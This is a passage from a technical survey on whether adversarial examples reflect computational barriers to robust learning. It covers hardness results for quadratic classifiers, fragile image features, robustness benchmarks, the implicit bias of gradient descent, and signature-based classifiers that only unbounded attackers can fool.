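Log-concave distributions are a broader family that includes Gaussians and uniform distributions on convex sets. For this family, *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) reports that no known proper algorithm beats exponential time in d. The best improper method fits a polynomial to the labels, but the sign of a polynomial can change several times over a short distance. The 2025 algorithm constrains the polynomial to be stable under random noise, then flips the label of any remaining point whose label differs from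 those around it. The resulting classifier has error within O(ε) of the best linear classifier's and boundary volume O(r + ε). The running time is again about d^(1/ε²), almost the same as for ordinary learning.

This correction step relies on the target being a single linear classifier. Lange and colleagues point out that two parallel boundaries can enclose a band much thinner than r, which the correction would erase. Their own algorithm for Gaussian data handles such targets.

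### Quadratic classifiers

A quadratic classifier outputs the sign of a polynomial of degree two, such as x₁x₂ − 3x₃ + 1. Without an attacker or noise, learning one is easy, because treating every product of two coordinates as a new coordinate makes the classifier linear, and linear programming can then find the weights.

An attacker changes many products at once, and the products constrain one another. Consider the polynomial

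2 + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃

at the input (0, 0, 0), with a maximum-norm budget of 1. Each product can reach −1, which might suggest that the attacker can lower the polynomial to −1. But among three signs, two must agree, so the sum of the products cannot fall below −1 and the polynomial stays at 1 or above. With many coordinates, finding the worst combination of signs is an NP-hard problem known as quadratic programming.

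Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, solve an easier, relaxed version of the problem that replaces each coordinate with a vector of bounded length and each product with an inner product. In the example, three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another lower the sum to −1.5. Adding the constant 2 gives a relaxed minimum of 0.5, which certifies that the classifier is robust at this input. If the constant were 1.25, the classifier would still be robust, but the relaxed minimum would be −0.25, which would not certify its robustness.

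If the algorithm finds no certificate, it projects the vectors onto a random direction to get an actual alteration. This preserves the polynomial's expected value but can enlarge the changes by a factor of order √(log n), where n is the number of coordinates. So the algorithm either certifies that no attack exists within the budget or finds one within a budget larger by that factor. Using this algorithm as the attack oracle in the ellipsoid method gives an efficient learner. If some quadratic classifier is perfectly robust to a budget of γ, the learner finds one that is robust to a budget of order γ/√(log n).

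Awasthi and colleagues also adapted the attack to networks with one hidden layer. They tested it on a network adversarially trained to recognise MNIST digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3. The attack found adversarial examples for 244 of 800 images on which a standard gradient-based attack had failed, so a failed attack is poor evidence of robustness, even for a small network.

### Why quadratic classifiers are hard to learn robustly

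Learning could still be easy even if one quadratic classifier is hard to check, because a learner might find another that is easier to check. Awasthi and colleagues rule this out by choosing on the order of n² labelled points so that every quadratic classifier that fits them must be close to p(x, z) = q(x) − z, where q is the polynomial from a quadratic programming problem and z is an extra coordinate.

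At one of the points, x = 0, z = 2γ and p = −2γ. An attacker with budget γ can lower z to γ and raise q(x) to γ²M, where M is the largest value of q over all choices of signs. This changes the label exactly when M exceeds 1/γ. A learner that finds a robust quadratic classifier whenever one exists would therefore reveal whether M is large.

Approximating M is also hard, so an efficient proper learner must lose a factor of at least (log n)^c in the budget, for some constant c > 0, unless NP-complete problems have quasi-polynomial algorithms. An efficient proper learner that loses none of the budget cannot guarantee a robust error below 1/4, even when a perfectly robust quadratic classifier exists, assuming only that NP-complete problems have no efficient randomised algorithms.

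### How this differs from cryptographic hardness

The reduction for quadratic classifiers applies only to proper learners. An improper learner could store the hard data set and label each new input by its nearest stored point in the maximum norm. If a perfectly robust classifier exists, points with different labels are more than twice the perturbation budget γ apart, so an altered input is still closer to its original than to any point with the other label. Nearest neighbours is then perfectly robust on data on which efficient proper learners fail. For linear classifiers with arbitrary noise and a slightly reduced budget, Diakonikolas and colleagues left open whether improper learners can be much faster.

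NP-hardness also implies only that every efficient learner fails on some data set, whereas the cryptographic tasks are hard for a random key, even for learners that may output a classifier outside the class. But the hardness of those tasks doesn't settle whether natural classes can be learned robustly. Awasthi and colleagues show that at least one natural class cannot be learned robustly if the learner must output a member of the class.

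The attacker's task can also be harder in the hard quadratic tasks than in the pseudorandom function task, where overwriting one bit is enough. Finding a damaging alteration can itself require solving a quadratic programming problem, so an efficient attacker may miss weaknesses that the learner failed to remove, unless it is allowed alterations larger by a factor of order √(log n).

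## Do these constructions explain the failures of real networks

Every hard task so far is artificial. Bubeck and colleagues suggested in 2018 that adversarial examples in practice may also be "an unavoidable byproduct of computational limitations of learning algorithms". Their theorem proves that such a barrier can exist, but not that one exists for classifying photographs. Their case for photographs was indirect. People seem to classify images robustly, so a robust classifier probably exists, and the paper's sample bound suggests that finding one needs only a moderate amount of data. The failures could then be due to limited computation or to nobody having yet discovered the right algorithm.

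### Fragile features in image data

The hard tasks combine an easy but fragile clue, such as a label bit, with a robust signal that no efficient learner can use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that image data contains fragile clues too. They define a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each x. A label bit is useful but not robustly useful, because its average is 1 without an attacker and an attacker can lower it to −1 by flipping the bit.

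Researchers tested whether images contain useful but fragile features by altering each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a different target class, then relabelling it with that class. An altered picture might still look like a dog to a person but have the label "cat". They trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled images and tested them on normal images with correct labels.

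| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class determined by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because its images' visible content always points to the wrong class. If every dog is labeled "cat" in training, a network that relied on what people see would call dogs cats on the test set and do worse than guessing. The networks must have learned from the tiny alterations, so the alterations contain real information about the classes.

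This also helps explain why an attack on one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the altered images. Attacks built for the original network most often fooled the architectures that had learned the most from those images.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues measured usefulness only for supervised classification, and that a truly useful feature should also help with other kinds of learning. Some adversarial examples may not involve such features at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that Nakkiran could construct such examples, from which a new network learns nothing useful.

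The fragile and robust features may also be less separate than a label bit and a codeword. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

### What remains without the fragile features

Image classification differs even more from the hard tasks when the fragile features are removed. Without the label bit, every efficient learner can only guess in the pseudorandom function task. Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from images. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network produced nearly the same activations for both. The adjusted image shares with the training image the features that the robust network uses. Its other features come from the unrelated image,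 so they carry little information about the training image's label.

Ordinary training on these images produced networks with good accuracy on the original test set and considerable robustness. When Ilyas and colleagues used an ordinary network as the filter instead, the resulting networks had almost no robustness. An efficient procedure can extract at least part of the robust signal in images, because adversarial training had efficiently produced the robust network used as the first filter. This holds even if the filter passed on knowledge from that network.

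Efficient learners can achieve better robust accuracy than guessing on images, which they cannot do on the cryptographic tasks. A computational barrier could still keep them below the best possible robust accuracy. Suppose that half of all inputs contain their label in a redundant code and the other half come from the pseudorandom function task. An efficient learner can classify the first half robustly but must guess on the second, so its robust accuracy stops at 75 percent, while a classifier with the key reaches 100 percent.

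### How large the gap still is

In 2018 the best defence on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy below 50 percent, when ordinary accuracy was above 95 percent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74 percent in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, about three points above the previous record, against an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They measured accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, so a better attack could still lower the figure.

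Progress since then seems to have been slow. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models for this budget on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, and none was newer than 2024. But researchers may simply have stopped submitting models.

The gap is wider on ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and fall into a thousand classes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested a range of RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet images, with half the perturbation budget used for CIFAR-10. One mid-ranking model classified 75.0 percent of the unaltered images correctly and 53.6 percent under AutoAttack. Weaker models scored as low as 38.8 percent under attack, and a few stronger models exist.

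Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether more computation would close the CIFAR-10 gap. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images. The fitted curve rises slowly and levels off at a robust accuracy near 90 percent, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. They estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. That is about a billion times what their record model used.

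The plateau at 90 percent can be explained by attacks that change what an image shows. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that about 10 percent of attacked test images no longer fit their original label, so that an altered horse, for example, no longer looks like a horse. The benchmark follows the constant-in-the-ball definition, so it counts the original label as correct even when the attack has changed the true one, and people also score about 90 percent. The gap between networks and people is therefore closer to 16 points than to 26.

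The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is weak evidence of a computational barrier because it describes one training method and one family of networks. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the earlier record with 20 percent less training computation just by choosing better sizes for the network and the dataset, and they conclude that further progress needs better algorithms and architectures. The formula also contains only power laws, under which the computation required grows polynomially as the remaining loss shrinks. The hardness theorems concern how computation grows with the size of the input, and a curve for images of one fixed size doesn't measure that.

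### Encryption from photographs

Degwekar and colleagues gave the main theoretical argument against a computational barrier in natural tasks. Their converse theorem implies that if image classification had such a barrier, it could be used to construct one-way functions. They consider this implausible, and suggest that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm can find it, but we haven't discovered that algorithm yet.

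The theorem's conclusion is plausible, since most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist. It would be surprising, though, if photographs contained one by accident. Cryptographers work hard to remove any structure that an attacker could exploit, and no comparable process removes structure from photographs.

But the theorem applies only when robust learning is hard against a single efficient attacker fixed in advance. Against such an attacker, robust learning becomes ordinary learning on altered inputs, because the learner can apply the attack to its own training images. The success of attacks tailored to one network doesn't show that any fixed attacker would do as well, so images could be hard to classify robustly in a weaker sense that doesn't yield any cryptography.

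Another problem for both sides of the argument is that the theorems are about families of tasks, whereas telling cats from dogs in photographs is a single task. To apply the theorems to it, we would have to say which other tasks belong to the same family, and there is no agreed way to do that.

### People as robust classifiers

If people classify images robustly, then a robust classifier exists and a brain can evaluate it in a fraction of a second. For images, that would rule out World 1, in which no robust classifier exists, and World 2, in which none is efficient to evaluate.

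The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. The images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study came from attacks on a network. Nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system, but an attacker who could might fool people far more often, so the 90 percent figure is at best an upper limit on human robustness to this kind of attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments by Gaziv and colleagues in which small changes to high-resolution photographs fooled people, especially when the changes came from attacks on a robust network. In earlier experiments by Elsayed and colleagues, attacks on ordinary networks fooled people who had little time to look.

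Even if humans were perfectly robust, that would not show that a robust classifier is easy to learn. In the pseudorandom function task, anyone with the key can classify altered inputs quickly, but no efficient learner can find the key from examples. In humans, evolution may have already done the search, which takes a lot of computation, so that children are born with most of what they need and learn the rest from experience.

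This reply can account for a search that merely needed a great deal of computation, but it fits poorly with cryptographic hardness. Natural selection favours organisms that do well on average over many situations, which makes it roughly comparable to a statistical query learner. Such a learner needs exponentially many queries to solve the hidden-layer task robustly. It also could not robustly solve the pseudorandom function task, since no efficient algorithm can. If evolution did find a robust visual system, the problem it solved was probably not of this kind.

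### Training that misses robust networks

Real networks may instead fail because of how we train them. Bubeck and colleagues discuss an early example by Gilmer and colleagues, who trained networks to tell points on one sphere from points on a larger sphere with the same centre. The networks had adversarial examples near most points, even though a rule that compares a point's distance from the centre with a threshold is robust and very easy to learn.

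Many networks usually fit the same training data, and gradient descent tends to find some of them rather than others. Researchers call this tendency its implicit bias. The networks that gradient descent finds are often accurate on new data, but they need not be robust.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training can produce a non-robust network even when a robust one exists. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs max(0, w·x + b) for its own weights w and b. Their training inputs have length √d in d dimensions and are nearly perpendicular to one another. A network with a separate neuron for each example can fit such data and withstand changes of order √d. The network is trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network fits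 the data, its weights approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the size of the weights while classifying every example correctly by a fixed margin. If the m training examples are split fairly evenly between the labels, a change of order √(d/m) makes any network that satisfies these conditions misclassify every example.

This theorem covers only the training inputs and needs fewer examples than dimensions. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both limits by studying data in k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. Gradient flow finds a network that classifies new inputs correctly but can be fooled by changing an input by order √(d/k). Another network of the same type withstands changes of order √d. Making the network wider doesn't help. The same change, up to its sign, works on almost all inputs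 and on every network gradient flow might reach, much like the universal and transferable attacks seen in practice.

A small example with 100 clusters, 50 for each label, shows where the factor of √k comes from. The cluster centres are perpendicular and have length 1. One classifier adds up an input's components along the 50 centres with label +1 and subtracts those along the other 50. At a centre with label +1, the result is 1. An attacker can bring it down to 0 by shifting each of the 100 components by 0.01 in the harmful direction. The whole change has length √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, although the centres are about 1.4 apart. A classifier that treats each cluster separately could withstand changes of almost 0.7.

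*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved that gradient descent does reach this kind of sum. After a finite number of steps from small initial weights, each neuron points approximately towards the average of all the cluster centres with its label. The proof needs the dimension to be at least of order k¹⁰, which is ten billion for ten clusters if the constant is one. But the same averaging appeared in the paper's experiments with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

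### Small changes that restore robustness

Modest changes to the training setup can produce a robust network on the same clustered data. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, changed the activation function so that each neuron's output is raised to a power, with a correction for the size of its weights. In the example above, cubing turns each shifted component of 0.01 into one millionth, but reduces the component along the input's own centre only from 0.99 to 0.97. The attacker's many small shifts then have almost no effect. Min and Vidal proved that a network with this kind of activation and separate neurons for each cluster is robust. They conjecture that gradient flow finds this network, and support the conjecture with a partial analysis and experiments.

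Li and colleagues kept the usual activation and changed the labels. If each training example is labelled with its cluster number, gradient descent learns the cluster centres separately, and the resulting two-class classifier withstands changes of order √d. Li and colleagues also describe a fragile network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly, so the improvement depends on which network gradient descent finds as well as on the labels.

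They tried the same idea on CIFAR-10 by merging its ten classes into two groups of five. Networks trained with all ten labels were more robust at the two-group task than networks trained with only the two group labels. But coarse labels can explain only part of the failures of real networks, because ordinary networks trained on all ten classes are still easy to fool.

Gradient descent can also be too slow even when its bias favors robustness. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network with two neurons and two training points, −1 and +1, with opposite labels. The most robust boundary is at 0, and gradient descent approaches it, but for almost every starting point the distance to 0 after t steps shrinks only like 1/ln t. Halving the distance that remains after a million steps would take about a trillion steps.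 This is a computational barrier in a sense, but it comes from gradient descent rather than the problem, since the midpoint of two numbers can be computed directly.

### Networks with random weights

Adversarial examples also appear in untrained networks. Vardi and colleagues review results by Daniely and Shacham, Bubeck and colleagues, and Bartlett and colleagues. These show that for any fixed input, many ReLU networks with random weights can be made to flip their output by a small change to that input. The results cover networks of different depths and widths.

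A small change to the input can flip the sign of a random linear function's output. Suppose the input has length 100 in 10,000 dimensions, and the weights are a random vector of length about 1. The output is typically about 1 in size, because a random direction is nearly orthogonal to the input. Moving the input against the weights by a distance of about 1, only 1 percent of the input's length, is then enough to change the sign.

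These results suggest that gradient descent usually starts from a fragile network. They leave open whether training removes the fragility, since trained weights are not random. They also provide no evidence about whether a robust classifier is hard to find, because they involve no learning task.

### Barriers for one algorithm

The theorems about gradient descent show that particular training methods fail on data that other methods handle easily. Frei and colleagues note that when the clusters are tight, the nearest-neighbour rule withstands changes of order √d, while the network trained on the same data fails at changes of order √(d/k). The clustered tasks therefore belong to World 5, where an efficient algorithm exists. In the pseudorandom function task, by contrast, no choice of activation, width or optimiser can help an efficient learner.

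The results on clustered data also concern ordinary training, whereas the 74 percent on CIFAR-10 comes from adversarial training, which minimises a different loss and has a different bias. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses linear classifiers under an attacker who may change every coordinate a little. In this setting, gradient descent on the adversarial loss approaches the classifier with the largest robust margin, which is what a defender would want. Implicit bias is thus a good candidate explanation for why ordinary networks are so fragile, but a much less developed one for why adversarially trained networks stop improving. There is some evidence that training details matter for adversarially trained networks too. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite findings that smooth activation functions can outperform ReLU under adversarial training, and that training for too long can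 reduce robust accuracy on new images.

Ilyas and colleagues draw almost the opposite conclusion from their filtered images. Since ordinary training on those images gives robust networks, they argue that vulnerability doesn't come from a specific training method. But their experiment changes only the data. In the clustered examples, changing only the training method can also restore robustness, so the fragility seems to depend on how the data and the method interact.

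### Observations that would separate the explanations

High accuracy on attacked training images is not evidence against a computational barrier. In the pseudorandom function task, a learner can store every training codeword with its label, decode each altered input, and look up the result. It then makes no robust errors on the training set but can still only guess on new inputs. We would therefore expect a large gap between training and test accuracy, like the one Schmidt and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, whether the cause was a lack of data, a poor training method, or a computational barrier.

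Adding fresh data is a more informative test. In the cryptographic tasks, no polynomial number of new examples helps an efficient learner. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy has kept rising, though slowly, as researchers added synthetic images. This is some evidence against a barrier at the current level of accuracy, but it can't rule out a barrier at a higher level, like the one at 75 percent in the mixed task.

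Researchers could also measure how the computation needed to reach a fixed robust accuracy grows with image size or the number of classes. A computational explanation would become much more plausible if this computation grew exponentially for very different methods while the data needed grew slowly. Exponential growth for only one method might just reflect a flaw in that method.

The most direct support would be an efficient attack, fixed in advance, that leaves images easy for people to recognise but defeats every network, including networks trained on many images altered by the same attack. Such an attack would come close to meeting the hardest condition of the converse theorem, so it might be possible to build cryptography from photographs.

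An efficient algorithm that classified attacked images as accurately as people do would show that computational hardness does not explain the failures of real networks, at least for those images and that attack budget. Continued failure to find such an algorithm would be much weaker evidence that hardness is the explanation, since researchers spent a long time looking for a faster 3SUM algorithm before they found one.

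## Classifiers that only an unbounded attacker can fool

Robust error counts every harmful alteration in the perturbation set, including those that nobody could find in practice. Encryption already relies on attackers having limited computing power, since an attacker with unlimited time could break any scheme that protects long messages with a short key. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2020) proved that a classifier can rely on this limit too. Their classifiers have weaknesses that an unbounded attacker can easily find, but an efficient attacker could exploit them only by forging a digital signature.

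### The security game

Cryptographers often define security through a game between an attacker and a challenger who follows fixed rules. Garg and colleagues' game has three moves:

1. The challenger draws training examples from the distribution D and runs the learner on them to get a classifier h.
2. The challenger draws one more example (x, y) and sends it to the attacker.
3. The attacker outputs an input x′. Before doing so, it may query h on any inputs it likes and draw fresh examples from D.

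The classifier h may reject an input as suspicious instead of labeling it. If the attacker changes x to x′, it wins when x′ is within the budget of b bit changes and h gives x′ a label other than y, but it loses if h rejects x′. If the attacker returns x unchanged, it wins whenever h does not answer y, so rejecting x counts as a mistake.

The separate rule for unchanged inputs prevents a classifier from getting a perfect score by rejecting everything. Under this rule, the attacker can beat such a classifier every time by returning x unchanged.

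A learner is computationally robust with error at most R if every polynomial-size attacker wins the game with probability at most R plus a negligible amount. The same definition applies to a single fixed classifier. If the learner and the sampler for D are efficient, the challenger can run efficiently too, so anyone who claims to have an attack can prove it by playing the game.

### Digital signatures

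A digital signature scheme lets someone vouch for a message using a secret signing key and a matching public verification key. The signer computes a signature from the message and the signing key, and anyone can check it with the verification key. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker that has seen the verification key and a signature on one message of its choice can produce a valid signature on a different message, except with negligible probability.

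Lamport's 1979 scheme builds digital signatures from a one-way function f. For each bit of the message, the signer picks two random strings r₀ and r₁ and publishes f(r₀) and f(r₁) as part of the verification key. The signer reveals r₀ to sign a 0 and r₁ to sign a 1. Turning a signed 0 into a signed 1 requires a string that f maps to f(r₁), and finding one means inverting f.

Lamport's signatures are longer than the message, but Garg and colleagues need signatures whose length is polylogarithmic in n, meaning at most a fixed power of log n. To get them, they hash the message to a short string before signing it and assume that some one-way functions take exponential time to invert. If they assume only that one-way functions exist, the signatures can still be as short as any fixed small power of n, such as n^0.01.

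### Signing every input

The first construction starts from any task and any classifier h for it. Suppose h has ordinary error α, but an attacker who changes b bits can fool it with a much higher probability β. Garg and colleagues build a new task around the original in three stages.

The construction first pairs each input x with a signature σ on x. The new classifier checks the signature, rejects the input if the check fails, and otherwise outputs h(x). An attacker who changes x to x′ therefore needs a valid signature on x′. Changing σ alone doesn't help, because the classifier then either rejects the input or still outputs h(x).

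This version has two flaws. First, the classifier needs the verification key, but a learner normally receives only examples. If the learner could also be given extra information, that information could simply be a robust classifier. Second, nobody without the signing key can generate new examples.

Both flaws disappear if the sampler creates a fresh pair of keys for every example and attaches the verification key to the input. But the attacker can then tamper with the key. In Lamport's scheme, the attacker could turn a signed 0 into a signed 1 by picking its own string r, replacing f(r₁) with f(r) in the key, and revealing r in the signature. If these strings are 256 bits long, this changes only about 256 bits in total, however long the key is.

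The last stage therefore encodes the verification key with an error-correcting code. The full input is

(x, σ, Encode(vk)),

where vk is the verification key and its codeword has n bits. Suppose the code can correct any n/8 changes. An attacker with that budget cannot affect which key the classifier uses.

### Why a successful attacker would be a forger

Suppose an efficient attacker with a budget of n/8 could beat this classifier with probability noticeably above α. We could then use it to forge signatures:

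1. Take a verification key vk whose signing key we don't know.
2. Draw (x, y) from the original task and ask the signer for a signature σ on x.
3. Give the attacker (x, σ, Encode(vk)) and y, and get back an altered input that contains x′ and σ′.
4. Output σ′ as a signature on x′.

The attacker sees exactly what it would see in the game, and the altered codeword still decodes to vk. If x′ equals x, the only label the classifier can give is h(x), which is wrong with probability α. If x′ differs from x and the classifier gives it a label, then σ′ is a valid signature on a message the signer never signed. The attacker therefore wins with probability at most α plus the negligible probability of a forgery.

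The classifier contains no secrets, so the proof also covers attackers who can read its code. The proof requires h and the original sampler to be efficient, because the forger has to run them to answer the attacker's queries.

An unbounded attacker can find an input x′, within b changes of the original, that h misclassifies, and then try every possible signature until one verifies. It doesn't change the key, so it needs at most b + ℓ changes, where ℓ is the length of a signature. The new classifier's robust error against this attacker is at least β.

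For example, let n be one million and let signatures have (log₂ n)² bits, or about 400. If ten changes can fool h, an unbounded attacker needs at most about 410 changes, while an efficient attacker fails even with 125,000. Searching through all the signatures could take 2⁴⁰⁰ steps. As n grows, the efficient attacker fails even with a number of changes linear in n, while the unbounded attacker succeeds with a number polylogarithmic in n.

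The size of this gap depends partly on how the input is laid out. The original task stays fixed as n grows, so the encoded key eventually makes up nearly the whole input. An efficient attacker may then have enough budget to replace all of x, but it still fails because it cannot sign the replacement.

### What rejection contributes

The attacker cannot cause a wrong label, but it can cause a rejection, usually by flipping a single bit of x. A rejection may be acceptable if someone can ask for the input again, but it is much less useful for a car that has to respond to a traffic sign.

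Rejection cannot help nearly as much against unbounded attackers. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a classifier that may reject and is robust at distance ε can be turned into one that always answers and is robust at distance ε/2. Given an altered input, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of it for a point that the first classifier accepts, and outputs that point's label. The original input is normally such a point, so the search succeeds. Any point it finds is within ε of the original, so its label is correct. Allowing rejection therefore at most doubles the distance that robust classifiers can withstand, if we ignore the search's running time, which may be exponential.

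This argument fails for the signed task because an exhaustive search for accepted points would also find inputs with forged signatures, which the classifier can misclassify.

### Classifiers that always answer

In Garg and colleagues' second construction, which doesn't use rejection, each input contains an encoded random string x, an encoded verification key, and n copies of a string σ. σ is a valid signature on x if the label is 1, and a random string that is not a valid signature if the label is 0. The classifier decodes x and the key, and answers 1 if at least one of the n copies verifies.

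To turn a 1 into a 0, an attacker must damage all n copies, which takes at least n changes and exceeds the budget of n/8. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker needs only one valid signature. An efficient attacker cannot produce one, but an unbounded attacker can find one and write it over one copy with at most ℓ changes. The classifier therefore has negligible error against efficient attackers but a robust error of 1/2 against unbounded ones, no better than guessing. However, the budget is a small fraction of the input. With n equal to one million and 400-bit signatures, an attacker can change only 125,000 of about 400 million bits, or 0.03 percent.

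A different classifier for the same task withstands both kinds of attacker. An attacker limited to n/8 changes can alter at most n/8 of the copies, so a classifier that outputs 1 only when most copies verify is always right. The second construction therefore separates the two attackers for one classifier, but not for the task.

*Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2022) gives a stronger separation with a design that signs the label itself. At the core of the task, each input contains an encoded verification key and a codeword that encodes a random label together with a signature on it. The code allows list decoding, meaning an efficient algorithm can find every message whose codeword is reasonably close to a damaged one. The classifier lists these messages, discards those with invalid signatures, and outputs the label that remains.

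If the codeword is nine times as long as the message, the classifier works even after an attacker changes two thirds of the codeword's symbols. The true label stays on the list of decoded messages, and an efficient attacker cannot add the opposite label with a valid signature. An unbounded attacker, however, can sign the opposite label, encode it, and copy a random half of the resulting symbols into the original codeword. The mixture looks the same whichever label was original, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

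The full task adds a second encoded copy of the label, masked with bits from a long secret string. A classifier that stores the whole string can unmask this copy and withstand unbounded attackers, but one that stores fewer than half as many bits as the string contains has a robust error above 1/3 against them. Against efficient attackers, a classifier does not need to store any of the string, so limiting the attacker can also reduce the size of the classifier a defender needs.

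*Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise*, by Micali, Peikert and colleagues, had already combined signatures with list decoding to send messages over a channel controlled by an adversary. No practical code guarantees recovery of the message if an unbounded adversary can change more than a quarter of the bits. Signing each message before encoding it raises the limit to almost half against an efficient adversary.

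### Adding signatures to a hard task

The first construction works with any task, including one that is hard to learn robustly. Garg and colleagues use this to obtain a task for which an unbounded attacker can fool any classifier an efficient learner produces, although a computationally robust classifier exists.

When signatures are added to the pseudorandom function task, with its label bit and secret key k, an unbounded attacker can set the label bit to 0 and forge a new signature with at most 1 + ℓ changes. As in the original task, an efficiently learned classifier can then only guess. Rejection doesn't help, because the classifier cannot distinguish an altered input with label 1 from an untouched input with label 0. If it rejects both, it makes a mistake on the untouched one.

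The robust error of every efficiently learned classifier is therefore at least 1/2 minus a negligible amount. Garg and colleagues state a bound close to 1, which is too high for a task with two equally likely labels, since a classifier that always gives the same label is right half the time.

A simple, computationally robust classifier for this task checks the signature and, if it is valid, reads the label bit. It makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs, efficient attackers cannot fool it, and a learner can output it without seeing any data. A classifier with access to k would also withstand the unbounded attacker.

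### What such a gap implies

Signatures require one-way functions, so these constructions all depend on cryptography. Garg and colleagues also proved a converse, that any similar gap between efficient and unbounded attackers requires some kind of computational hardness. Suppose efficient attackers beat a learner with probability at most α, unbounded attackers beat it with probability at least β, and β exceeds α by at least one over a polynomial. If the learner is efficient, and generating examples and measuring the distance between inputs are easy, then some problems in NP are hard on average. More precisely, an efficient program can generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution, but no efficient algorithm can find a solution with more than negligible probability.

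The program acts as the challenger. It trains a classifier, draws a test example, and outputs a formula whose solutions are the alterations of the example that would win the game. The formula has a solution with probability at least β. An efficient algorithm can solve it with probability at most α, because a solution wins the game and no efficient attacker wins with probability above α.

Amplification then widens the gap. Suppose α is 10 percent and β is 50 percent. The program bundles 1,000 such formulas, and solving a bundle means solving any 300 of them. On average at least 500 of the formulas have a solution, so the bundle is almost always solvable. An efficient algorithm solves at most 100 on average, so it solves a bundle at most a third of the time. If the program requires solutions to all of many independent bundles, the algorithm's chance of success is negligible, by a standard theorem.

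This conclusion is weaker than the existence of one-way functions, because the program produces the formulas without having their solutions. The converse theorem of Degwekar and colleagues does yield one-way functions, because its program has the label of the example it alters. In their 2019 preprint, Garg and colleagues leave open whether a gap between attackers also implies one-way functions.

Worst-case hardness alone does not protect a classifier. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example near a given input is NP-complete. But the paper also tests seven standard attacks on small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example could be computed. The best result overestimated this distance by only 2 to 5 percent on average, so an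 unbounded attacker would have had little advantage on these networks.

### Inputs without signatures

Most photographs and documents carry no signature, so the constructions may have little bearing on real classifiers. Garg and colleagues accept that their task may look ad hoc, but reply that nobody had previously proved that computational hardness could help robustness at all. They also argue that there are exponentially many ways to alter a high-dimensional input, so an efficient search might miss many weaknesses that an unbounded one would find. This second argument is weak on its own, because gradient-based attacks usually succeed despite equally large sets of alterations. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) had already proved that when an input's coordinates are independent, efficient attackers can find damaging changes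 to a small fraction of them.

If the designer can add redundancy to the inputs, a simpler defence is to encode x itself rather than a verification key. The classifier would decode x and apply h, and its error would stay at α against every attacker within the code's tolerance, whether or not the attacker is computationally bounded. The first construction proves that a gap between bounded and unbounded attackers is possible, but it is not the best way to protect a task of this kind.

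Signatures become more useful when the attacker has no fixed budget. Suppose a camera signs each image with a built-in key and the classifier stores the matching verification key, as in the first stage of Garg and colleagues' construction. That stage's flaws matter less here, because the manufacturer can ship the verification key with the software. The classifier then rejects any image altered after signing, however large the change. The full construction reads the key from the image file, which would be unsafe here because an attacker without a budget could replace the image, the signature and the key together.

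A camera's signature does not protect against changes made before the camera takes the picture. If someone puts a sticker on a traffic sign, the camera will sign an image of the altered sign. An attacker could also submit an old image with a genuine signature. Micali and colleagues solve the same problem with old messages by having the sender include a counter, so that the receiver can pick the newest message. A camera could similarly sign the time, but it would still sign a new photograph of a screen showing an altered image.

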